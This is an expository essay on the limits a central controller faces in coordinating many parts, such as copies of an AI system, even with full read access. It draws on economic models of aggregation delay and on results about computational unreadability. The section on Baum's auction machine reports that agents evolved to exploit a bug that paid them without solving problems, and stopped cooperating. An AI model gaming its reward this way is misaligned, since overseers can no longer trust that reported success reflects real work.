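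The machine is a collection of small programs, called agents, each with its own store of money. Before every step, the system holds an auction for the right to act. Each agent simulates what it would do, estimates the value of the resulting position, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then collects the next winner's bid and any reward for solving the problem.

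Suppose one agent wins with a bid of 4 and improves the position. A second agent then bids 7 to take over, finishes the task and collects a reward of 10. Each makes a profit of 3, although only the second received the reward. If the first agent had made the position worse, the next bid would have been below 4 and the first agent would have lost money. Rich agents create slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system deletes agents whose money falls below their starting capital.

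The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World, in which the machine must copy a stack of coloured blocks using blocks scattered over three other stacks, moving only the top block of a stack each time. It earns a reward only if it signals that it has finished and the copy is correct. In the best run, hundreds of agents acting in turn solved almost 90% of problems with a 200-block stack to copy. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried or surveyed managed at most eight blocks.

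The 200-block result depended on a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the machine reached about 50 blocks, still far more than the other methods. The machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, but then stopped improving because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by random changes to the agents' programs.

The auction rules mattered a great deal. When Baum and Durdanovic picked winners by a lottery weighted by the bids, instead of always choosing the highest bidder, the machine never got beyond six blocks. When a bug or a design change let agents get money without solving problems, the agents evolved to exploit it and stopped cooperating.

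The bids in Blocks World condense a complicated position into one number for how promising it is. They don't need to convey hidden facts about the blocks, because any agent can inspect every block. Hayek's single mind would use rates of equivalence for a similar purpose, and the results suggest that such numbers can be useful even when all the data are open to inspection.

The experiment provides much less evidence about dispersed knowledge. Baum and Durdanovic considered an economy in which agents would trade information, but they had not found a way to make one work. They also did not compare the auction with a controller that could read the agents' programs and choose among them directly. In the auction, an agent has to simulate its actions before it can bid, and most of that computation is wasted.

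### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Baum's design with language models. All the agents in a group use the same model but follow different written instructions, and each can do only part of the task. On financial research questions, for instance, each agent can use only one of four tools. The groups are small, with 10 to 17 agents, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

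On a set of mathematics problems, a market of agents built on a small Llama model raised its joint accuracy from 15.9% to 57% in its best run, but its average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent that could tackle whole problems scored 51.9%, so the market did worse on average.

Qi and colleagues also tested the system on the financial questions with parts removed. The full system averaged 52.5% accuracy, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. Removing the auction lowered the system's average to 48%. Removing exploration, which replaces bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions are meant to correct the old agents' mistakes, lowered it to 26%. In this test, the group gained far more from trying out new agents than from using bids to decide which agent should act.

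## If reading is free, what does it cost to combine what is read?

Hayek argued that some knowledge would be out of date by the time a central board had combined it, but he did not work out how long the combining would take. Economists have since built models that calculate this delay. The models assume that everyone wants the same thing, nobody hides anything, and data are free. The only limit is the time a processor, which may be a clerk, a manager or a machine, needs to deal with each item. A controller with full read access and loyal parts would be in nearly the same position, so the models show which costs it would still face.

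*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) divides organisational economics into two branches. The more developed branch studies how to motivate people with different aims. The other, which includes this work, studies how to coordinate people who share a purpose but need time and energy to read, talk and think. The economics of teams belongs to this second branch. It can compare the benefits of giving a piece of information to one member or another, but it has to take the costs as given. Later models calculate those costs from what each processor does at each step.

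### How long it takes to add up a thousand numbers

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. The standard task is to add N numbers. In one step, a processor can read one number and add it to a running total. Addition stands for any operation that can combine items in any order and grouping, such as finding the best of a set of projects.

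One processor needs N steps to add N numbers. Several processors can share the work, but then they must combine their subtotals. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) describes the arrangement Radner found to be fastest. The P processors divide the numbers equally and add up their shares at the same time. They then pair off, and one member of each pair adds the other's subtotal to its own. The number of subtotals halves at every step until one remains. If P is a power of two that divides N, this takes N/P + log₂ P steps in total.

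When the numbers don't divide equally, a remainder of N mod P numbers is still unread after the first stage, and the processors have to merge it with their P subtotals. The general formula is therefore:

delay = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, with ten numbers and four processors, the first two steps leave four subtotals and two unread numbers. Merging these six items takes three more steps, for a total of five.

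For 1,024 numbers, the formula gives the following delays. The last column counts every number or subtotal that some processor has to read.

| Processors | Steps | Items read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 2,047 |

The first 31 extra processors save 987 steps and add only 31 items of reading. The next 480 save 26 steps, and the last 512 save none, because the processors finish their own shares one step sooner but need one more step to merge the results. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998) argue in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing* that resources should be measured by the time managers are busy rather than by the number of managers. They find that Radner's conditions for an efficient network hold under either measure.

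Van Zandt and Radner note in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1996) that combining n items in this way takes at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 steps, however many processors are available. For 1,024 items, the minimum is 11 steps.

Sending messages causes none of this delay. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) uses a standard model from computer science in which all processors share one memory, so each has full read access to what the others have stored. Each processor reads two numbers at a time, and adding up 1,024 numbers still takes ten steps.

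A processor that could read more items at once would need fewer rounds. In a revised version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) suppose that each operation combines up to k items and takes δ units of time. A decision can then reflect at most k^⌊d/δ⌋ items from the last d units of time. They assume only that some such limit exists for every d, and call this the "iron law of delay". If a controller could read 32 items in one operation, it would need two rounds for 1,024 items. But if reading each item takes one unit of time, those two rounds take 64 units in total, whereas ten rounds of reading two items take 20.

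The delay arises because the organisation has to reach a single decision. Van Zandt and Radner imagine n firms that each choose the better of two projects. If an administrator can compare two projects in one period, n administrators can finish all the choices in one period, however large n is. If the firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, the administrators can no longer do all the comparisons at once, and the choice takes more than log₂ n periods. For 50 firms, that means at least six periods instead of one.

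Combining items also gives errors more chances to occur. Schulte and Grüner study processors that try to find the best of several options by comparing two at a time, with a fixed probability of discarding the better one. If that probability is 5%, their formula implies that one processor working through 1,024 options ends up with the best one less than 2% of the time, because an option compared early has to win hundreds of comparisons. With 512 processors in Radner's arrangement, the best option goes through only ten comparisons and is chosen about 60% of the time. More processors improve both speed and accuracy here, but the result is still much less reliable than a single comparison, which is right 95% of the time.

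### What delay does to information

Eleven steps may sound short. Whether they matter depends on how much the parts' situations change in the meantime.

Suppose each part has a queue of work whose length has a correlation of γ from one step to the next. If the queue is 10 items longer than average now, the best forecast is that it will be 10γ items longer than average at the next step and 10γ^d items longer after d steps. Forecasts made from data d steps old explain a fraction γ^(2d) of the variance in queue length. With γ = 0.9, that fraction is 81% for data one step old and about 10% for data 11 steps old. It is less than 0.1% for data 37 steps old, which is what 32 processors would deliver for 1,024 parts.

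If 1,024 parts each forecast their own queue from the latest reading, the sum of their forecasts explains 81% of the variance in the total, provided the queues vary independently. A controller that adds up all 1,024 readings before forecasting explains about 10%, because it uses the same readings much later.

A controller can reduce the damage by staggering its readings. Van Zandt and Radner illustrate this with a firm forecasting the total demand of four sales offices. They describe four procedures, and the last column shows how well each would do if γ were 0.9.

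| Procedure | Age of the four figures, in steps | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One manager adds four figures from the same period | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 43% |
| Two managers share four figures from the same period | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 53% |
| One manager always reads the newest figure | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 61% |
| Two managers always read the newest figures | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 59% |

Sharing the work helps when all the figures come from the same period, but it hurts slightly when the managers read the newest figures, because one of them spends the last step reading a colleague's subtotal instead of a fresh figure. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than hear a subordinate's summary of the previous five days.

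They also prove that sharing a decision among managers can be a mistake however many offices there are. If the offices' demands are independent and the loss from an error is its square, then for any γ up to √½, or about 0.71, it is best for one manager to compute each decision, even if employing managers costs nothing. The threshold comes from what a manager can read in the last step. A fresh figure explains γ² of one office's variance. A report from a subordinate who has long been reading one figure per step explains γ⁴ + γ⁶ + γ⁸ and so on, which adds up to γ⁴/(1 − γ²). The two are equal when γ² is one half. Above the threshold, the best number of managers per decision grows without limit as the number of offices rises.

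In Radner's model, a decision can use at most one reading that is one step old, two that are at most two steps old, four that are at most three steps old, and so on, doubling each time. With γ = 0.9, the controller with 1,024 parts can therefore explain no more than about 13% of the variance in the total, however it mixes old and new readings.

### Costly data and costly computation

Van Zandt and Radner analyse the same firm twice to separate the problems of size that come from the cost of data from those that come from the time computing takes. In the sampling problem, the firm may have to pay for each observation, but it can compute anything instantly. In the computation problem, all past observations are free, but computing takes time. Full read access makes data easy to get, so a controller that has it faces the computation problem.

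In both cases, a firm has to forecast the total demand of its n offices in every period, and Van Zandt and Radner ask how the cost per office changes as n grows. They find three effects:

- The diversification effect favours large firms. When the offices' demands vary independently, some of the ups and downs cancel out, so the total is less variable relative to its size.
- The Arrow effect, which they name after the economist Kenneth Arrow, also favours large firms. If information about one office helps to forecast demand at the others, a large firm can spread the cost of processing it over more offices.
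- The aggregation delay effect works against large firms. Because a decision can use only so much recent data, recent data about one office crowd out recent data about another.

Aggregation delay is absent from the sampling problem, so wherever the two problems give different results, the limit on computation is responsible.

Their Theorem 2 isolates the effect, assuming that the offices' demands are independent and that the cost of an error is its square. In the sampling problem, the cost per office is the same for firms of every size, because each should gather the same data about each office as a one-office firm would. In the computation problem, most of the data a large firm uses are old, and its cost per office approaches that of a firm with no information. With γ = 0.9 and free processors, a one-office firm leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. A two-office firm leaves 27%, because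 it has to read one of its figures a step earlier, and a firm with 1,024 offices leaves at least 87%. If computing were instant, the figure would be 19% at every size.

(Delay isn't always to blame for limits on size. Theorem 1 keeps the squared error but lets the offices' demands move together. Large firms then do badly in both problems, because a shared error grows with the number of offices and the penalty grows with its square.)

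### Why a large unit cannot copy several small ones

Economists have often argued that a large firm can always do at least as well as several small ones, because it can run copies of a small firm's factory side by side. The puzzle of selective intervention extends this reasoning from production to management. Van Zandt and Radner answer that a firm can copy production this way but not a central decision. If a firm with 1,024 offices copies the forecasting of 1,024 one-office firms, it still has to combine the 1,024 forecasts into one forecast of the total. Combining them takes time, so its decision rests on older data than the small firms use.

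Van Zandt and Radner argue that if the large firm skipped the last stage and let every office act on its own forecast, it would become several small firms again, even if one person owned them all. They compare this to separate companies that have many shareholders in common.

This reply depends partly on how Van Zandt and Radner define a firm. Their model allows only two arrangements, one decision for the whole group or no coordination at all. A controller that usually leaves its parts alone and steps in occasionally fits neither. They acknowledge that they may underestimate how large a firm can get because they ignore decisions made lower down within firms, and that they may overestimate it because they ignore coordination between firms through markets and contracts. The theorem therefore shows a cost of making decisions centrally, which is only one of the things a controller could do.

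### When a larger unit still does better

Theorem 3 gives two conditions under which delay does not prevent increasing returns to scale, meaning that the cost per office never rises with size and usually falls. First, demand at each office is a common level, which changes over time, plus random noise that is independent across offices and periods. Second, the loss is "scalable", which means that the loss per office depends on the average error per office.

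Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system face the same shifting mix of requests. A controller of all 1,000 can choose to read only as many copies as a controller of ten would, form the same estimate of the common level just as quickly, and apply it to every copy. The same computation then serves 100 times as many copies. This result depends on the controller being free to ignore data. Van Zandt and Radner contrast their model with an older approach in which a firm has to process one figure from every office before it decides, so its data must get older as it grows.

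How much should such a controller read? Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm of fixed size that tracks one changing quantity through noisy observations. If it takes n observations at every step and needs d steps to combine them, its average squared error is:

error = (variance of the noise)/n + d × (variance of one step's change)

More observations reduce the first term but increase d. Suppose the noise has a variance of 16, one step's change has a variance of 1, and combining n observations takes 1 + log₂ n steps. The error is 17 with one observation, 6 with eight or sixteen, and just over 11 with 1,024. If the variance of one step's change rises to 4, the best number of observations falls to two or four. In both cases, a controller that can freely read 1,024 parts would have a smaller error if it combined only a small number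 of them.

Meagher and colleagues find that as the environment becomes more stable, the best number of observations rises if managers cost nothing. If managers have to be paid, the best staff size rises at first and then falls, because a few managers can keep up with an environment that hardly changes.

Theorem 3's conditions also favour the centre because a part's own situation differs from the common level only by unpredictable noise, so the parts have no local knowledge worth using. Theorem 4 keeps the scalable loss but allows a part's own circumstances to last for a while. In the sampling problem, large firms keep their advantage, and a firm several times the size of another always has a lower cost per office. In the computation problem, Van Zandt and Radner construct an example in which one-office firms do better than firms of any larger size. Both the common level and the local circumstances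 change slowly in this example, and managers cost almost nothing. Pooling data would help to distinguish the common level from local circumstances, but the resulting delay outweighs that benefit. They describe the example as robust, meaning that its result doesn't depend on exact values, but it doesn't show how often delay outweighs the benefits of sharing information.

### Leaving some decisions lower down

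In models where an organisation can make decisions at several levels, it doesn't have to choose between one central decision and none at all. Van Zandt's 1994 paper considers a centre that divides a resource among n "shops" whose needs keep changing, as a controller might share out chip time among its parts, for example. If the centre gathers the data and makes every allocation itself, the delay is 4 + log₂ n periods, where the 4 is for arithmetic that takes the same time whatever n is. Alternatively, it can divide the resource among groups of shops and let an office in each group divide that group's share.

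With 1,024 parts, a single centre allocates chip time using data that are 14 periods old. If the parts are split into 32 groups of 32, each group's office uses data nine periods old, while the centre compares the groups using data 18 periods old. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive periods, the data used within groups explain about 15% of the variance instead of 5%, and the data used between groups explain about 2%. The extra level raises the number of operations only from 3,073 to 3,201. Memory in this model is shared, so the centre can read everything the group offices can. The offices use more recent data because they have fewer items to combine.

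In the preliminary paper *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt (2002) lets the number of levels grow with the organisation. If processing is free, no size is too large. Putting several independent groups under a new top office always brings some benefit, because the new office only moves resources between the groups and leaves their internal decisions unchanged. The argument for selective intervention predicts this result.

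As the organisation grows, the top office works with older and older data, and the value it adds per subordinate shrinks towards zero. The cost of processing per subordinate stays the same, so unless that cost is zero, the top office is not worth running once the organisation passes some size. Van Zandt remarks that such an office is remote from daily operations because of accumulated delay, even though it has access to the raw data.

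The integration cost in this model is milder than the one in Theorem 2. Adding a controller doesn't make the parts worse off, but its contribution eventually fails to cover the cost of its computation. This result depends on the controller leaving urgent decisions to the parts. Van Zandt finds that if the number of levels is fixed, so that the top has to decide more as the organisation grows, there is a limit on size even when processing is free.

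### How many units headquarters can handle

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig address the same limit without modelling time. Full read access would remove one of the two obstacles in their model, the difficulty of transferring knowledge to headquarters, but it would not increase processing capacity, which is the other.

Their Proposition 3 gives a condition under which a company does better if headquarters owns all the assets than if each local manager owns one:

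λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

There are N managers, each working with one asset, and headquarters can process K assets. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more an extra unit of investment produces when headquarters directs the assets jointly. The local autonomy α is the share of an investment's return that a manager could obtain without headquarters.

With 100 managers and α = 0.5, if headquarters can process ten assets, the right-hand side is 10 × (1 + 0.5 × 101/99), so λ has to exceed about 15.1. Coordination would then have to make investment about fifteen times as productive. If headquarters can process all 100 assets, λ has to exceed only about 1.5, so coordination would have to raise the productivity of investment by about half.

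The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when λ is lower, for instance if headquarters' own investments are especially valuable. It also assumes that all managers are alike and that λ is the same whichever assets headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption.

The factor N/K comes from incentives. When headquarters owns assets but doesn't process them, their managers have less reason to invest than if they owned the assets themselves. The gains on the K processed assets have to make up for this. A mind whose parts need no reward for working hard would not suffer that loss. If its controller could process ten parts out of 100, it could let the other 90 carry on as before. The threshold of 15.1 therefore doesn't apply to such a mind, although the gains from coordination would still be limited to the ten processed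 parts.

The model also treats K as fixed, whereas in Radner's model it depends on how old the data are allowed to be. Combining data from ten parts takes at least five steps, and from 100 parts at least eight. If the correlation from one step to the next is 0.9, the share of variance explained falls from about 35% after five steps to about 19% after eight. Raising K from 10 to 100 just by adding processors would lower the multiplier a controller needed, but it would probably also lower the multiplier the controller achieved, because the data would be older.

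Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect K to rise partly because language models can now take in hundreds or even thousands of pages at once. But they think even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to the periphery, because signals take time to travel. Mars rovers act on their own because of this delay, and trading firms place their programs close to the exchange to save milliseconds. At high clock speeds, the delay matters even across a single chip. Contracts between machines would also remain incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. A local system may therefore need the authority to act when something unforeseen comes up.

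### The controller's speed relative to its parts

A step in these models has no fixed length. Van Zandt and Radner say that adding numbers stands for slower work, such as reading reports and judging which of them to believe. A computer can add 1,024 numbers almost instantly, but a controller that has to understand what 1,024 copies of an AI system are doing needs much longer for each copy, and the copies keep working while it does this.

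The controller's speed therefore matters only relative to the rate at which its parts' situations change. In Van Zandt's 2002 model, b measures the correlation between a part's situation now and one unit of time later, and µ is the time a processor takes for a task. The two affect the freshness of information only through b^µ, so faster processing has the same effect as slower change. Suppose again that the parts' situations have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. If the controller takes ten steps for each of theirs, its 11-step calculation lasts only 1.1 of their steps, and the data explain about 79% of the variance instead of 10%. If the parts then speed up tenfold too, as they might if they run on the same kind of chip, the figure drops back to 10%.

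Companies may face a similar race. Van Zandt and Radner cite an early study that linked information technology to smaller firms. Faster processing should have made larger firms possible, but they suggest it also makes each firm's competitors change course faster. They leave this question to further research.

If the controller is fast enough, doubling the number of parts adds only one step to the minimum delay, so a million parts need 21 steps. If the correlation from one step to the next is 0.999, data 21 steps old still explain about 96% of the variance. But finishing in 21 steps takes about 500,000 processors. With 1,000 processors, the job takes 1,010 steps, and the data explain only about 13%. A controller can therefore keep up with a growing number of slowly changing parts only if its processing capacity grows almost in proportion.

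These figures also hold only if the information can be added up. Once numbers have been added into a subtotal, no processor needs to read them again. Plans are often harder to combine, because a conflict between two parts' plans may show up only in a direct comparison of the two. With 1,024 parts there are 523,776 pairs to compare, so 512 processors that each compared one pair per step would need 1,023 steps, compared with 11 steps to add up 1,024 numbers.

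## Can something be fully readable and still not be known?

The optimistic argument assumes that a controller knows whatever it can read. The models of delay similarly assume that a processor understands each item as soon as it has read it. But a controller may need a fact that it can derive from what it has read only by a long calculation. If the calculation is long enough, the controller will never learn the fact, even though nothing is hidden from it. A mind that reads itself faces a different difficulty.

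### A number that anyone can read and nobody can factor

Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find the first factor, 89, on the 24th attempt. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication.

For large numbers, finding the prime factors is much harder than checking them. The encryption standard RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking, uses a 617-digit public number that is the product of two secret primes. The public number determines the primes, and anyone who worked them out could decrypt the messages.

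AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, and in late November rumours spread that one had broken RSA. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours were false. The result the AI company Anthropic published on 30 November concerned a different family of encryption methods.

People have factored smaller numbers of this type. In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored one with 862 binary digits, or bits, using the best method known for large numbers. This took about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). An Anthropic engineer factored an 896-bit number the same month, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). A 2,048-bit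 number is roughly 100 billion times as hard to factor as the 862-bit one, by the usual formula for the method's running time.

Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a paper Google published in November 2026, reporting that its AI system Cogentic found a better theoretical guarantee on how long factoring takes than the one mathematicians had relied on since 1992. But the methods already in use seemed to run about that fast, so the new guarantee wouldn't speed up factoring in practice.

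The guarantee also falls short of polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Even a polynomial method might be too slow to help. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the hypothetical example of a method that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number of n bits. At a billion billion steps per second, it would need about 41 million years for RSA-2048. This doesn't prove that a fast method is impossible, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published one.

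Inside a mind, the example holds only if the primes can't be read from memory. If a part picks two primes, multiplies them and keeps all three numbers in memory, a controller with read access can look up the primes. It can't if the part has erased them, or if the product came from outside the mind. Read access therefore lets the controller see what a part would otherwise keep secret, but it can't supply an answer that no part holds in readable form.

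### How much information a reader can use

The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, does not account for this difficulty. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for a reader with unlimited computing power. By this measure, the 617-digit number contains complete information about its factors.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on the reader. Let X be what the reader sees, Y what it wants to predict, and V the set of prediction methods it can use. Given a value x of X, a method f in V assigns a probability to each possible value of Y. If the true value is y, the method's penalty is −log f\[x](y), which is zero if f gave y a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks.

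H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this formula gives Shannon's measure.

For example, suppose two parts each have a switch that is on or off at random, and a controller must predict whether the switches match. Without looking, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If its methods can take account of only one switch, looking doesn't help, because a match is equally likely whether that switch is on or off. The penalty is still 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. A controller that can take account of both switches always predicts correctly, so it gets 1 bit of usable information.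 Shannon's measure is 1 bit for both controllers.

Now let another component compare the switches and write "match" or "differ" beside them. The limited controller can read that note, so its usable information rises from zero to 1 bit. Shannon's measure stays at 1 bit, as a theorem called the data processing inequality requires. The theorem holds that no calculation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y:

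I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Shannon's measure of information assumes a reader who can do every calculation, so doing one in advance adds no information. But a reader with limited computing power can benefit a great deal from a calculation someone else has done. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. Language-processing methods can predict a lot from a plain message and almost nothing from the encrypted version, even though someone with unlimited computing power could turn either into the other.

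Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information and so violating the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, describes it as computation making existing information more usable, without violating the inequality. They differ only in wording, since everyone agrees that the inequality holds for Shannon's measure.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas Shannon's measure is the same in both directions. Someone who has the two primes can easily predict their product, but someone who has only the product can predict very little about the primes.

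The formula assumes that the reader uses the best method in V, but a real controller first has to find it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the likely error when estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. It is larger when V contains a richer variety of methods. A controller with many methods may therefore need a lot of practice on a part before it can use all the information those methods could extract.

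### What looks random depends on the reader

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, support the same conclusion without specifying what the reader wants to predict. They consider all the programs that can model some data X within a time limit T. Each program has a length in bits, |P|, and gives every possible version of the data a probability. The better the program fits, the fewer bits someone needs to record the actual data with its help. P\* is the program for which these two lengths have the smallest total on average. Finzi and colleagues then split the total in two:

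S_T(X) = |P\*|

H_T(X) = average of log 1/P\*(X)

S_T is the epiplexity, the structure in the data that a reader with time T can learn. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, everything in the data that looks random to that reader.

Pseudorandom generators show how much this can differ from Shannon's measure. They stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from truly random bits. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, Shannon's measure is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time reader, the random content of such a sequence is close to its full length and it contains almost no learnable structure. Their proof assumes that such generators exist and describes what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only illustrative.

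A limited reader can also find structure that an unlimited reader doesn't need. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited reader could predict any later state by applying the rules. A reader with less time does better by learning the shapes that appear, such as "gliders", which travel across the grid. Likewise, a controller may predict a part best by learning its regular behavior instead of tracing every step. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a given task, so a controller could learn a lot about a part and still miss a fact that a decision depends on.

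### What Rice's theorem rules out

A controller usually needs to know what a part will do as well as what state it is in. If the part is a program, no general test can always tell from the code whether it will ever do some particular thing. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, shows that this limit applies to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

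The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A test that could report whether any given program ever prints the word "password" could also be used to decide whether any program stops, so no such test can exist. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output, and then prints "password". The new program prints the word only if Q stops, so testing it would reveal whether Q stops.

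The theorem still allows a controller to check features of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain instruction. The controller can often establish what a particular program does, especially if the programmer wrote it to be easy to check. It can also use a test that is sometimes inconclusive and accept only the parts that pass, but it will then reject some parts that would have behaved well.

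The theorem also doesn't apply if a part's inputs have a maximum length and the part always finishes within a fixed number of steps. The controller could then try every input. For inputs of 20 bits, this takes about a million runs. For 300 bits, it takes more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe. An artificial neural network of fixed size that reads a limited amount of text meets these conditions. The controller could check it completely in principle, but this would take far too many runs, so it needs a faster method. Such a method may not always exist, since cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a fully readable network can have properties that no efficient method can find.

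### Worst cases and typical cases

Rice's theorem is about the worst case. A test isn't general if it gets even one program wrong, but the programs it gets wrong might be rare among those a controller meets.

Encryption relies on problems that are hard in the typical case. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding one factor of a random number is often trivial. RSA is secure only because its users choose numbers with two large prime factors. Finzi and colleagues formally state this requirement by defining a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, every efficient method has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output.

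The parts of a mind could resemble either case, depending on where they came from. Someone who wanted to make a part unreadable could build it around a problem that is hard in the typical case. Training that shapes a part only to do its job well doesn't particularly push it to be hard or easy to read. The theorems can't settle which case such a part resembles, so finding out requires measurements on real networks and brains.

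The gap between the effort a part uses to do something and the effort a reader needs to understand it can also matter when it is much smaller than encryption requires. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have built schemes in which breaking the code takes only about the square of the effort of using it. With a gap that size, a controller would need a million steps to work out what a part did in 1,000, and would usually be too late to step in.

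### Hayek on a brain that explains itself

In his 1952 book on psychology, *The Sensory Order*, Hayek argued that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations, though he accepted that it could explain the general principle on which it works. Physicists can explain ocean waves in this way, although they will probably never predict the shape of a wave at a given place and moment. The obstacle with waves is practical, because there are too many variables to measure and handle, but Hayek thought the brain's limit was absolute.

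In Hayek's theory, explaining something means classifying it, or building a model of it from elements the brain has already classified. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings, n, under which an apparatus classifies it. If the object may or may not belong under each heading, there are on the order of 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the apparatus must be able to respond differently to each. Hayek takes this larger number as the complexity of the apparatus. With ten headings, the object's complexity is 10 and that of the apparatus is about 1,000.

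He concludes that an apparatus must be more complex than anything it classifies, so it can't classify an object that is as complex as itself. An apparatus that builds models must be even more complex, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.

One of his illustrations is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many lengths. Another is a calculator whose highest possible result is 999,999,999. 500 million pairs of different numbers add up to that result alone, so the number of calculations the calculator can perform is too large for it to display.

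Hayek thought a more complex brain might explain ours, though not itself. He also saw no contradiction in people building a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. Calculators already give answers their designers couldn't have foreseen.

Hayek compared his argument to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, finds that Hayek first published the argument in 1943 and didn't mention Gödel in connection with it until 1962. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, concludes that the connection is an analogy or metaphor. Gödel's proof therefore doesn't support Hayek's argument.

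The argument fails because Hayek counts only the headings that describe the object as it is, but counts every response the apparatus could give. The object could also have been in any of about 2ⁿ combinations, so the two counts roughly match if he counts possibilities for both. They also roughly match if he counts actual states, because the apparatus gives one response at a time and n switches are enough to record it. The apparatus also needs to detect whether each heading applies, but n separate headings require n detectors, not 2ⁿ.

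Ordinary computers are a counterexample, because they can run an emulator, a program that reproduces every step of another machine, even one of the same model. The emulation is slow and needs some extra memory, but it doesn't need a computer of a higher order of complexity.

### A program can contain its own text

Hayek had another reason to doubt that a mind could describe itself completely. A full account of how the mind represents the world would have to include a representation of that representation, then a representation of that one, and so on without end.

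A program can avoid this regress by containing instructions for producing its own text instead of a finished copy. The trick also works in English:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out exactly the line above. The quoted words are both the instruction and the text to copy, so the line doesn't need to contain another copy of itself.

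In 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that for any procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that applies the procedure to its own text. A program can therefore count its own instructions, search itself for errors or simulate itself step by step.

However, a program's text is not the same as its current state. A mind with 1,000 bits of memory can inspect any of those bits when it needs them, but it can't also store a copy of all 1,000, because the copy would fill its whole memory. It therefore can't keep a complete record of what the bits were a moment ago.

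### Predicting one's own decisions

Kleene's theorem also shows why a complete self-description doesn't give a mind complete foresight. If a method could read any program and forecast its yes-or-no decision in advance, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own text and then does the opposite, making the forecast wrong. The method could avoid this error only by taking so long that the program has to decide without the forecast.

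In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) analyzes a version with a time limit. Each decision-maker has a fixed number of steps in which to answer yes or no, and failing to answer in time counts as no. A program can now predict every answer, simply by running each decision-maker until its time is up. But Lloyd shows that any method that works for all decision-makers must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker itself.

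The reason can be shown with a table that has a numbered row for each decision-maker, a numbered column for each problem, and the decision-maker's answer in each cell. If some method could work out every entry within the time limit, a new decision-maker could use it to give the opposite of the first decision-maker's answer on problem 1, the opposite of the second's on problem 2, and so on. The new decision-maker would also keep to the time limit, so it would have its own row in the table, say row 50. On problem 50, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

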